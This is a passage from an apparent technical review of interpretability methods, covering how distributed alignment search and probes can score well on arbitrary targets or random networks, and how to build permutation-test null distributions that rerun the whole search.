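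Subspaces can also be chosen without optimizing for the output. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the residual stream into perpendicular subspaces so that every activation has a close neighbour within each one. They then patch each subspace and measure the effect. In five tests based on known mechanisms in GPT-2 small, they scored how strongly the effect was concentrated in a few subspaces, with 0 meaning an even spread. The average was 0.71 for their subspaces and 0.21 for random ones with the same ranks. Their search did not use the effects of patching, so it could not have selected subspaces for producing them.

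## Does the search also succeed on arbitrary targets and untrained networks?

If a patching search succeeds in a network with random weights, or makes a trained network output words unrelated to the task, it can't have found a mechanism for the task. Such experiments show how high a score the search can reach without finding one. Several developers of DAS have tested it this way.

### "Yes" and "no" from a random network

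Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced Boundless DAS in *Interpretability at Scale*. The method learns the rank of the subspace as well as its orientation. They applied it to Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, which they prompted to say yes only if a price lay between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

They then tested four algorithms that would solve the task. At the best layer and token position, interchange accuracy (the share of patches that give the predicted output) reached 90% for an algorithm that checks the lower limit and 86% for one that checks both limits. It reached 70% for an algorithm based on the midpoint and 72% for one based on the interval as a whole.

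Reviewers asked whether these scores meant much, so Wu and colleagues added controls for the algorithm that checks both limits:

| Search | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alpaca, trained subspaces (layer 10, one token) | 83% |
| The same place, random subspaces | 53% |
| LLaMA-7B with random weights, trained subspaces | 0–69%, depending on the token |
| Always giving the most frequent answer | 66% |

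Random subspaces are a weak control because they are not optimized. The network with random weights is a better control because the full search runs on it. That network answers almost none of the questions correctly, but at some tokens the search forced it to output "yes" or "no", without distinguishing between them. The search could also shift probability to "dog" and "give", but Wu and colleagues report no separate score for this.

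The subspaces from the random network scored 0% on changed prompts and 0% in a second network with different random weights. Those from Alpaca kept working, with an interchange accuracy of 95% with a new price range, 83% with irrelevant text before the prompt, and 83% when the model had to answer "True" or "False". Wu and colleagues conclude that the structure in the random network arose by chance, and they expect this to be more likely in very large models.

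The changed prompts separate these two cases clearly, but a false subspace in Alpaca might be harder to expose. A random network almost never outputs "yes" or "no", so a patch has to make it produce these words at all, which can easily fail in a new context. Alpaca already answers yes or no, so a misleading patch would only have to change which answer it gives. The random-network control also covered only the first layer.

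### What do "dog" and "give" reveal about DAS?

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) turned a collection of grammar tests into a benchmark for methods that find directions, and used the same two words in its control tasks. Each of the benchmark's 29 grammatical tasks contains pairs of sentences that differ in one feature and require different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The researchers patched along a single direction in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 400 examples to find each direction and another 100 to test it.

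Patching from the plural sentence into the singular one should make "are" more likely. The score is the log odds-ratio,

log [ (p(is) / p(are) before the patch) × (p(are) / p(is) after the patch) ].

Suppose "is" is nine times as likely as "are" before the patch, and "are" is nine times as likely as "is" afterwards. The effect is then log(9 × 9) ≈ 4.4. If the patch doesn't change the ratio, the effect is zero. The effect depends only on this ratio, so it can be large even when both words remain very unlikely. For each layer, Arora and colleagues took the largest average effect across the parts of the sentence, then averaged these values over layers.

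The control task keeps the sentences and the two classes but replaces the correct words with "dog" and "give". In a task about gender, for instance, "dog" replaces "he" and "give" replaces "she". Selectivity is the real effect minus the control effect at each place, again using the best part of the sentence in each layer. These are the results for Pythia-1B:

| Method | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
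| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference of class means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Axis of greatest variance | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Random vector | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With natural logarithms, an effect of 10.74 multiplies the odds of the other word by about 46,000, compared with 39 for the probe. But DAS can also produce much of this effect for arbitrary words. Its selectivity was 3.34, so its control effect must have averaged at least 10.74 − 3.34 = 7.40 at the places where it had its largest real effects. If the control effect had been smaller, those places alone would have given DAS a higher selectivity.

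The probe's selectivity exceeds its effect, so some of its control effects must be negative. A negative control effect means that a patch intended to favour "dog", for example, made "give" relatively more likely. At the places that determine the probe's selectivity, its real effect averages at most 3.66, so its control effect there must average −0.58 or less.

Such reversals can easily happen by accident. Renaming the classes doesn't change where they lie, so a probe trained to separate them finds the same direction for both tasks. Its training doesn't determine whether that direction favours "dog" or "give". Choosing the best place after the subtraction then tends to select places where the accidental effect is negative. Random vectors show the same pattern, with a selectivity at least as high as their effect in all nine models. The probe's extra 0.58 is therefore not evidence of a better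 direction.

The control also differs between the methods, because DAS can search again for a direction that favours "dog" over "give", while the probe's training doesn't use these words. Selectivity therefore subtracts what DAS can achieve with arbitrary targets, but only a side effect of the probe's direction, which was found without reference to any output. So the probe's higher selectivity doesn't show that its direction is closer to the one the network uses.

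The ranking changes with model size:

| Pythia model | DAS effect | DAS selectivity | Probe selectivity | Difference-of-means selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 2.8B | 8.88 | 2.57 | 4.15 | 3.31 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS has the largest effect at every size, but the probe is more selective than DAS from 160 million parameters upward, and so is the difference of means from 1.4 billion. By the same subtraction as before, the control effect is at least 53% of the DAS effect in the smallest model and at least 75% in the largest. One likely reason is that larger models have wider activations, which give DAS more numbers to adjust. The probe also had a small advantage, because Arora and colleagues reported the better of two probe settings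 for models above 70 million parameters.

DAS also found effects in versions of Pythia-1B saved during training, and even in the model before training began. Still, in the two tasks examined, DAS and the probe largely agreed on which layers and parts of the sentence mattered most. The size of a DAS effect may therefore be inflated, but how it varies across layers and parts of the sentence may still be informative.

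### Can any network match any algorithm?

DAS rotates the activation space, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs, and rotates back. One could replace the rotation with any invertible function φ, which may also bend the space. The patched activation is then

φ⁻¹(φ(h_B), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_A)).

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on φ, one can align any network with any algorithm for its task, so that every patch produces exactly the output the algorithm predicts. The theorem makes five assumptions:

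- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because φ can compute the algorithm's variable, so the network doesn't have to. Each input produces a different activation, so φ can recover the input from the activation and compute the variable's value. It stores that value in one coordinate and a record of the input in the others. After the swap, these coordinates determine what the algorithm would output, and φ⁻¹ maps them to an activation that makes the network produce that output.

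The third assumption can fail, because some language models may have words that no final activation can make the most likely choice, though Sutter, Minder and colleagues consider this rare in practice. A more important limitation is that the theorem proves only that φ exists. Constructing φ requires complete knowledge of the activations and the network, which they compare to extreme overfitting. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn φ from examples.

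Their experiments show that learning it is often possible. They used reversible neural networks as φ and tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on the task in which GPT-2 had to choose between two names. The algorithm's only internal variable was whether the name order followed the pattern ABAB or ABBA. With random weights, every model reached near-perfect interchange accuracy. They could also align the algorithm with the models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which don't learn the task even after full training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

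In the 410-million-parameter model, a φ with eight layers aligned almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of rotations, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the model's and came close to perfect only at the end. This seems to favour rotations as a test of what the model has learned, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

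The choice of φ can also change conclusions about where a variable is. In a small network that compares two pairs of objects, rotations worked much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, as in the original DAS experiments. Someone using only rotations might conclude that the variables were no longer there, but non-linear maps found them at every layer. For an algorithm that copies the first object, however, even the non-linear maps stayed near 50% accuracy, probably because they were too small.

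### Are linear maps safe?

Restricting φ to linear maps rules out the construction in the theorem, but a linear patch can still connect unrelated parts of a network. Suppose two classes of input differ by Δ along a unit vector u. They don't differ along a perpendicular unit vector s, but moving the activation along s changes the output. Patching along an equal mix of u and s then moves the activation by Δ/2 along s, as in the two-dimensional example of a misleading patch. The output therefore changes with the class, although the network never connects u with s.

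This helps explain why DAS works for "dog" and "give" and in untrained networks. An untrained network's activations still depend on its input words, which provides u, and some small change in those activations will raise almost any output score, which provides s.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call such a connection a parasite feature. The misleading directions in GPT-2's MLPs are a special case, in which u has no effect on the output and s is dormant. More generally, the network can normally use both u and s, but for different purposes. The patched activation may then resemble one the network often produces, so penalizing unnatural activations wouldn't necessarily prevent the problem.

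With rotations, the size of the false effect is limited, because a patch has to read and write along the same vector. A general invertible linear map allows two vectors, a for reading and b for writing:

h_B + (a·h_A − a·h_B) b, where a·b = 1.

Choosing a = u + s/m and b = m s satisfies the condition and moves the activation by mΔ along s. The researcher can make m as large as they like, so even a slight difference between the classes can produce a big change in the output.

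Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists if the classes are well separated, some direction reliably switches the output, and activations within a class don't vary too much along the separating direction. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. Their experiments used a rotation followed by an invertible linear map of two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than DAS.

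First, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control the number of its verb in Pythia-1B. A patch from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" was supposed to replace "is" with "are". English has no such rule, so a model doesn't need it to handle grammar well. The patches still had strong effects on held-out examples. Rotations had weaker and less consistent effects.

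The second experiment tested a more plausible mechanism. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and researchers had suggested that it uses a variable for carrying the one. If so, patching that variable from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find this variable, but a search using the slightly more flexible map found a plane in which such patches worked.

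Several results suggest that the plane does not contain the variable the model uses. Removing the plane from the activations lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13. The small drop may be real, and other components may have compensated for the rest. Within the plane, the direction that separated carry from no-carry problems was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. In subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the corresponding directions could be aligned. The search could also use the carry signal to change the sum by amounts other than 10, which no rule of addition would explain.

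### Does generalization solve the problem?

Philosophers of mind have faced a similar problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an early view on which a physical system performs a computation if some mapping translates its states into those of a computational model. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this view was too permissive. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that the system must also respond to interventions as the model does. This still leaves open which mappings to allow, and they argue that the best way to approach that question is to ask how well an explanation generalizes and predicts.

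Testing generalization exposes some false alignments. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained their maps on one set of names and tested them on another, interchange accuracy was low. The maps had probably stored facts about particular names, much as a probe stores arbitrary tags for particular words. Testing on new sentences with the training names would not have revealed this.

But parasite features can generalize well. A direction that separates "man" from "woman", or one that makes verbs plural, will also work in new sentences. The patch fails only if the test changes something the false connection depends on. For example, a test could ask for a different output that depends on the same variable, as Wu and colleagues did when they replaced "yes" and "no" with "True" and "False". This can catch a patch that only favours certain words, but not one that controls a more general property,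 such as whether a verb is plural.

Restricting the map therefore helps. In the addition experiment, the failure of rotations to find a carry variable was a useful warning. But a search limited to low-rank rotations could also miss concepts that the network does represent. There is growing evidence that a single direction can't capture how networks represent some concepts, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps if there is independent reason to expect a linear representation.

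### How many explanations fit one small network?

Many explanations can score perfectly even when the search uses no optimizer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively.

They first searched for circuits, meaning subsets of the network's neurons and connections, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit's neurons could be labelled as logic gates in 535.8 ways consistent with their activations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. They then searched for neurons that could hold the variables of two candidate algorithms, and found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

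These explanations make different claims about the intermediate steps. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". If a network's neurons pass the test for both, the test doesn't show which one the network computes. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't reveal where in the network a variable is represented.

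Méloux and colleagues also increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. Among the networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number found rose from 38 to 910,000 in searches that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in searches that started from algorithms. The circuit counts are lower limits because the researchers skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit searches, and fewer than 2% did in the algorithm searches.

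Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models perform far more tasks, which may constrain how they do each one, but they are also vastly larger. XOR is also an unusually permissive example because it has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so many different gates fit the same activations.

To test a more complex case, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers, which were as narrow as the XOR network, because the rest was too large to search. Those layers contained 3,209 valid circuits.

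Méloux and colleagues think an explanation can be useful without being unique, since several may be equally good for predicting or controlling a network. But someone who claims that a network computes a particular variable in a particular place needs a reason to prefer that explanation to the alternatives. In these experiments, neither a perfect score nor a preference for the simplest circuit singled one out.

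## How do you build a null distribution that includes the optimizer?

Most of the control scores so far have been single numbers or averages. They show roughly how well a search can score without the claimed mechanism, but not how often it scores as well as the real search did. To measure that, a researcher can rerun the entire search many times, each time with new meaningless targets. Statisticians call this a permutation test when the meaningless targets are the real ones in shuffled order.

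*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) studies two such tests. The first shuffles the labels to check whether a classifier has found any real class structure, and computational biologists already used it extensively by 2010. Golland and Fischl applied the same idea to classifiers that distinguish two groups of medical scans. Their problem resembles probing because the data have many dimensions and few examples.

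### The procedure

1. Choose one number that measures success, such as held-out accuracy at the best layer, before looking at any results.
2. List every choice that depends on results. The usual ones are the layer, token position, rank, norm limit, learning rate, random seed and stopping point. Turn each into a rule that a program can follow, such as "train with five seeds and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy".
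3. Run the search on the real targets under these rules and record the result.
4. Shuffle the targets.
5. Run the entire search again, including every choice from step 2, and record the result.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with a new shuffle each time, until there are B null results.
7. Compute p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

Suppose the real search reaches 71% and B is 199. If 3 of the 199 null results are 71% or higher, p = (1 + 3)/(199 + 1) = 0.02.

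The added 1 counts the real result. If the targets are meaningless, their real order is one more random order, so the real result is equally likely to take any rank among the 200. The chance that it lands in the top four is 4/200, or 0.02. A result that beats all 199 reruns gets p = 1/200 instead of zero, because 199 reruns can't show that something never happens by chance.

The formula also makes some reported p-values easy to check. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) measures how much the joint effect of two interventions depends on their order, and compares the result with 100 random pairs of directions. With 100 null results, p can't be lower than 1/101, or about 0.01. The observed value was at the 8th percentile, which gives a p of about 0.09, but the paper reports p < 0.0001. Dividing by the standard error of the null average, instead of the spread of individual null results, could produce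 such a small number. The paper calls this a permutation test, although the random pairs don't repeat the search that produced the two directions.

Step 2 is the hardest to do honestly. A researcher who tried three datasets and dropped two can't easily turn that decision into a rule, and may have to test the final method on new data instead. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) avoided the problem in six follow-up tests by writing down what would count as a pass before training any of the models.

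### What happens if only the labels change?

The direction has to be recomputed each time the labels are shuffled. If the shuffles reuse the direction that the search found, even pure noise can look highly significant. For example, with 1,000 random points in 4,096 dimensions, the difference-of-means direction separates two meaningless classes by about 4.05 standard deviations. Along that direction, the points form two clumps, one for each class. Shuffling only the labels puts about half of each clump in each new class, so the two class averages nearly coincide. The null gaps then average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the original gap appears to be 28 standard deviations above chance.

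If we recompute the direction after each shuffle, the null gaps are also about 4.05, so the real gap is ordinary. Keeping the direction fixed gives a false null because we chose that direction using the real labels, not the shuffled ones.

*The Granularity Axis* (2026) ran both versions on real activations. It studies a direction that is supposed to order 75 social roles on five levels, from micro to macro. The evidence for the correct order was strong when the researchers kept the direction fixed and shuffled only the labels, but weaker when they rebuilt the direction after each shuffle. The paper describes the first result as conditional on the observed direction and doesn't claim that all its tests were significant.

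Keeping the direction fixed is valid if the search, including the choice of layer, did not use the labels being shuffled. For example, a researcher can find a direction on one set of prompts, then test whether that particular direction predicts the labels of a second set by shuffling only the second set's labels.

A full rerun can involve several nested steps. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used only 100 prompts to fit and score probes with 8,192 inputs each. It scored them by cross-validation, in which each prompt is held out in turn, and set the penalty on large weights by a second round of cross-validation within the training part. It then repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer, shuffling the labels each time. One test in *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) likewise chooses the penalty again in each of 1,000 permutations.

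### How does choosing the best of 32 layers change the threshold?

Suppose a probe at one fixed layer classifies 400 held-out examples with meaningless labels. Its accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and it exceeds 54.1% about 5% of the time. If the researcher tries 32 layers and their results are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds 54.1% is 1 − 0.95³² = 81%. The best layer's accuracy averages about 55%. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the threshold for the best layer has to rise to 57.4%.

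Neighbouring layers usually have similar activations, so the right threshold is between 54.1% and 57.4%. The reruns give this threshold automatically. In each one, the researcher trains probes at all 32 layers and records only the highest accuracy, called the maximum statistic, so the null results reflect whatever correlation the layers have. Nichols and Holmes (2002), in *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging*, explain how permutation tests can account for the many comparisons in brain scans, where researchers run a separate test at every point in the brain.

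*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows how much choosing the best layer can raise a null score. Its probes predict correctness in medical question answering. With shuffled training labels, their AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, slightly below chance. At the best layer, it averaged about 0.56 across 16 combinations of model and writing style and reached 0.622 in one of them. With real labels, the scores were between 0.71 and 0.77, higher than any of these. But a real best-layer score of 0.60, though well above 0.488, would be within the range that shuffled labels produced at the best layer.

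*Excess Separability* (2026) includes the choice of layer in its test for whether benchmark questions have leaked into a model's training data. At each layer, the researchers subtract the accuracy of a classifier that uses only nuisance features, which are differences between the questions unrelated to leakage. They take the largest remainder over all layers and recompute this maximum for every shuffle.

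A threshold based on the plain maximum across layers can be too strict for some of them. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the same shuffling procedure at every layer and got null distributions of very different widths. The width was negatively correlated with the effective dimension of the layer's activations, with rank correlations from −0.78 to −0.98 depending on the model. The width grew with depth in some models and shrank in another, so each layer needs its own null.

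For example, suppose chance results have a standard deviation of 2 points at layer 10 and 6 points at layer 30. A real result 8 points above average at layer 10 is four standard deviations above average, but at layer 30 chance results are at least 8 points above average about 9% of the time. To correct for this, the researcher can rescale the results at each layer before taking the maximum, by subtracting the average of all B + 1 results, including the real one, and dividing by their standard deviation.

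The rules must also cover ties. Jiang trained small networks to track how deeply brackets are nested, and in every architecture the probes reached exactly 100% accuracy at two to four consecutive layers. The "best" of these layers changed with the random seed, and so did later measurements made at that layer. Jiang therefore took the shallowest layer within 0.5 points of the highest accuracy.

### Which labels can be swapped?

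The formula for p assumes exchangeability, which means that if the claim is false, the real arrangement of labels was as likely as each arrangement the shuffling can produce. Swapping labels freely between examples meets this condition only if the examples are independent.

The earlier example had 1,000 activations in 50 groups of 20 near-copies, with one label per group, and a false gap of 2.8 standard deviations. Shuffling the 1,000 labels individually gives null gaps of about 0.63, so the false gap would seem highly significant. Shuffling labels between whole groups gives null gaps of about 2.8.

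*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) addresses this problem in recordings of brain activity, where all recordings of one person have the same diagnosis. For one model, the researchers shuffled diagnoses between participants and gave each person's new diagnosis to all of that person's recordings. For another, they averaged each participant's recordings before training the probe. That second model's probe scored 0.670 when distinguishing two kinds of dementia, compared with a null average of 0.517. But the null scores had a standard deviation of 0.106, and 9 of the 100 shuffles did at least as well as the real diagnoses (p = 0.099).

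Sequences need more care because their labels follow a pattern. In Jiang's bracket task, the label at each position is the current nesting depth, which starts low and changes by one at every step, so a probe can predict it fairly well from position alone. Shuffling individual labels would destroy this pattern and make the null too easy to beat. Jiang instead gave each sequence all the labels from another sequence, in their original order. This preserves the typical depth at each position but breaks the link between the depth and the actual brackets.

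| Task | Uniform guessing | Guessing from position | Probes on shuffled trajectories | Probes on real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of ones so far | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.8–50.2% | almost 100% |
| Nesting depth of brackets | 9.1% | 24.2% | 24.2–24.3% | 100% |
| Combined effect of a series of swaps and rotations | 16.7% | 17.7% | 17.5–17.9% | 93.8% for the transformer, almost 100% for the others |

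Position alone accounts for nearly all of a depth probe's 25% accuracy, even though 25% would look impressive compared with uniform guessing. Jiang used ten permutations, which is enough to estimate an average but too few to produce a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

What to shuffle depends on what the examples share:

| Structure of the data | What to shuffle |
|---|---|
| All tokens from a document have the same label | labels between documents |
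| Each word has the same label wherever it occurs | labels between words |
| Labels within a sequence depend on one another | whole label trajectories between sequences of the same length |
| A template or scenario produces several prompts with different labels | the names of the labels, in the same way for all prompts from that template |
| Examples come in matched pairs with opposite labels | the two labels within each pair |
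| Length, position or another nuisance predicts the label | labels between examples that match on the nuisance |

*Same Evidence, Different Target* draws a random one-to-one renaming of the four labels for each scenario (a group of related examples) and applies it to the whole group. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) swaps category labels only between words of similar length.

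Shuffling can also change the task unintentionally. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a search compares pairs of answer options, and the null relabels the options separately for each question. The shuffled training data contained many more distinct pairs than the real data. If these pairs had split into unconnected groups, the search could not have compared options from different groups, and the null would have been too weak. In a check of 200 shuffles for every training split, the shuffled pairs always formed a single connected network, while the real pairs formed between one and three, so the null search was not at a disadvantage in this respect.

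Having few independent groups limits how small p can get. With six documents, three in each class, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so p can't go below 1/20. If the number of arrangements is small enough, the researcher can try them all. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* does this for an analysis with twelve grids of clues, trying all 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of sign flips.

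### Which null answers which question?

The same formula works with null results from other sources than shuffled labels, but the conclusion changes with the source.

| Null | What the researcher changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Example-level shuffling | which example has which target | Could the search have fitted accidents of this sample? |
| Consistent arbitrary targets | the rule connecting inputs to targets | Could the search have succeeded with any rule of this kind? |
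| Random locations | the layer, position or attention head | Does the chosen place work better than other places? |
| Rotated activations | the axes of the activation space | Does the result depend on individual neurons, or on how later layers read the activations? |
| Reinitialized weights | the trained weights of the network | Did the network have to learn something for the search to succeed? |

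Example-level shuffling and consistent arbitrary targets can lead to opposite conclusions about a steering vector. Suppose a researcher trains one vector to make a model answer "yes" to 100 questions, and it succeeds on all of them. Shuffling requires some "no" targets, so the researcher randomly assigns "yes" to 50 questions and "no" to the other 50. A constant vector pushes the model in roughly the same direction on every question, and if it produces "yes" everywhere, it matches only half of these targets. The null results therefore stay near 50%, and the real result of 100% gets the smallest possible p-value. But with a consistent arbitrary target, such as "dog" for every question, the same search might also succeed on all 100, in which case the real result would not be unusual.

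The difference comes from how similar the gradients are across questions. If all 100 questions have the same target and the average cosine between their gradients is 0.14, one shared vector has about 39% of the effect that separate vectors would have. Reversing half of the targets at random cancels the shared part of the gradients, and the effect falls to √(0.86/100), or about 9%. If the gradients for "dog" also have an average cosine of 0.14, the effect is again about 39%.

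Mehrafarin and Konstas raised LLaMA's average accuracy from 46% to 85% by rotating one activation towards a direction built separately for each question. When they averaged these directions over a task and used the average for every question, accuracy stayed at 46%, even on the questions used to build the directions. A constant vector was of little use when each question needed its own answer, so example-level shuffling is a very weak test of one. It is a much harder test for a search that optimizes a separate vector for each question, because such a search can often produce the shuffled answers too.

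To get a p-value from arbitrary targets, the researcher can draw 199 words at random and train a vector for each. The researcher must then assume exchangeability, because no shuffling guarantees it. "Yes" is a more natural answer to many questions than "dog" is, so it could outscore the random words even if its direction has no special role. Drawing only words to which the model already assigns about the same probability as "yes" makes the comparison fairer.

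Random locations can also provide the null distribution. Wang and Veitch's edits matched the ceiling at 5 of 24 random heads, so a candidate head that also matched it would have a p-value of (1 + 5)/(24 + 1) = 0.24.

Rotations are easy to misuse. Rotating all the activations in the same way preserves every distance and angle between them, so a linear probe whose penalty treats all directions equally reaches exactly the same accuracy. Every null result then equals the real one, and p is 1 however strong the signal is. A rotation is useful for testing claims about individual neurons, because it mixes them. In a patching experiment, the researcher can also pass the rotated activations to the later layers, which then receive activations unlike those they were trained on.

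Two other comparisons have narrower purposes. Ojala and Garriga's second test shuffles each feature separately among examples of the same class. This preserves how each feature differs between the classes but breaks the connections between features, so it shows whether a classifier relies on those connections. *What Would Falsify It?* draws random directions with the same covariance as the activations to test whether a typical direction changes the output. These directions are not found by searching, so the paper also refits its whole procedure on shuffled labels to test whether the fitting alone can produce the effect.

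### Dead salmons in a random BERT

The dead fish in the brain-scanning study seemed to respond to photographs because the standard analysis tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the error in a BERT model with random weights. The researchers passed 300 sentences from film reviews through the model, averaged the activations over each sentence, and computed the principal components at every layer. Some components correlated with the reviews' sentiment at p < 0.05, as about one in twenty unrelated components would by chance. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance in cross-validation.

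According to the paper, correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. A probe's success on a random network can be harder to dismiss because it may not be due to chance. Even a random network passes on information about its input words, and a word like "awful" is strong evidence of a review's sentiment.

Researchers can account for this by running the same method on many random networks and applying the same formula for p. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this with 100 random networks for each of three probing tasks.

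| Task | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, BERT | every layer much better | no layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences, BERT | clearly better | only the middle layers significantly better, and by much less |
| Coordinates of places from their names, Pythia-160M | clearly better | significantly better in the last layers |

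For the places, the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and they still explained about 38% after passing through all the random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the word vectors, so the network had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with chance would suggest.

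A layer that fails this test may still contain plenty of information, because the test measures only what the trained network adds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that much of the information about parts of speech is already in the word vectors and survives random layers.

Passing the test is also easy to overinterpret. It only rejects the hypothesis that the trained network is just another random network, which was already implausible. Training changes the lengths and correlations of activations as well as their content, and any of these changes could make a probe more accurate. Testing on random weights also doesn't measure how well the search could fit arbitrary labels on the trained network, so a study of a trained network needs shuffled labels too.

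The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- **Estimation error.** Results vary with the seed, the data or the settings, or the researcher has not corrected for the number of tests.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch.** The measured quantity is not the one in the claim, as in the slide from "decodable" to "computed by the network".

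The random BERT combines estimation error with mismatch. Standard statistics deals with estimation error, and well-chosen nulls address much of the mismatch. Neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper presents as the deepest problem. In the small XOR network, for example, all the explanations with perfect scores would do equally well against any null.

### How many reruns are enough?

With B reruns, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). For B = 20 this is 0.048, just below 0.05, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that testing need not take much compute. A small B doesn't make false alarms more frequent, but it makes a real effect easier to miss. With B = 20, a single null result above the real one raises p to 2/21, or 0.095. Suppose null searches match or exceed the real result 2% of the time. The probability that all 20 score below it is 0.98²⁰ = 67%, so the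 test misses the effect about a third of the time. With B = 199, up to nine null results can match or exceed the real one before p rises above 0.05, and the test misses the effect less than 1% of the time.

For probes, even thousands of reruns can take little compute. The network runs only once, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations. *Excess Separability* uses linear probes whose predictions are the labels multiplied by a matrix that doesn't depend on the labels. The researchers compute this matrix once for each layer and split, then multiply it by each set of shuffled labels. This saves them from training 125,000 probes (1,000 shuffles for each of 24 layers plus the input, with five-fold cross-validation). They estimate that the whole permutation stage takes seconds on a laptop. The shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression, which many probing studies use.

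Steering vectors, soft prompts and DAS take more compute, because every training step runs through the network. If one search over all layers takes 10 hours, 20 reruns take 200 hours and 199 take almost 2,000. The safest way to save time is to shrink the real search and the null searches equally, for example by fixing the layer in advance or using fewer training steps. The test stays valid for the smaller search, although it may be less sensitive. With 199 reruns planned, a researcher can also stop once ten null results have matched or exceeded the real one, since p can no longer fall below 11/200 = 0.055.

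Other shortcuts can make p too small. One is to run the null searches with settings tuned on the real labels, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did for their control probes. Fully tuning a few null searches would show how much this matters. Pooling null results from all layers is risky because their widths differ.

Fitting a normal distribution to 20 null results can produce a tiny p-value, but that p-value depends on the shape of the upper tail, which is hard to estimate from 20 results. The maximum over many layers has a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. With 32 independent layers, a fitted normal distribution would give p = 0.001 for a result whose true p-value is about 0.005.

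A weaker null search, with fewer steps or no tuning of its own, can still save time when the claim is false. If it matches the real result, there is little reason to run the full version. If it falls short, the researcher still has to run the full search on shuffled targets before claiming that the real result is unusual.

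## What evidence shows that the network itself uses a direction?

Beating a null distribution shows that the real target was easier for the optimizer than the control targets, but not why. The desired output may have been more likely from the start. Suppose a model answers questions with "yes" 30% of the time and with a typical control word 0.1% of the time. A researcher trains one vector for "yes" and one for each of 199 control words, and each vector multiplies the odds of its word by e² ≈ 7.4. "Yes" then rises to 76%, while a typical control word rises to about 0.7%. "Yes" beats all 199 control words (p = 0.005), although the search worked equally well for every word.

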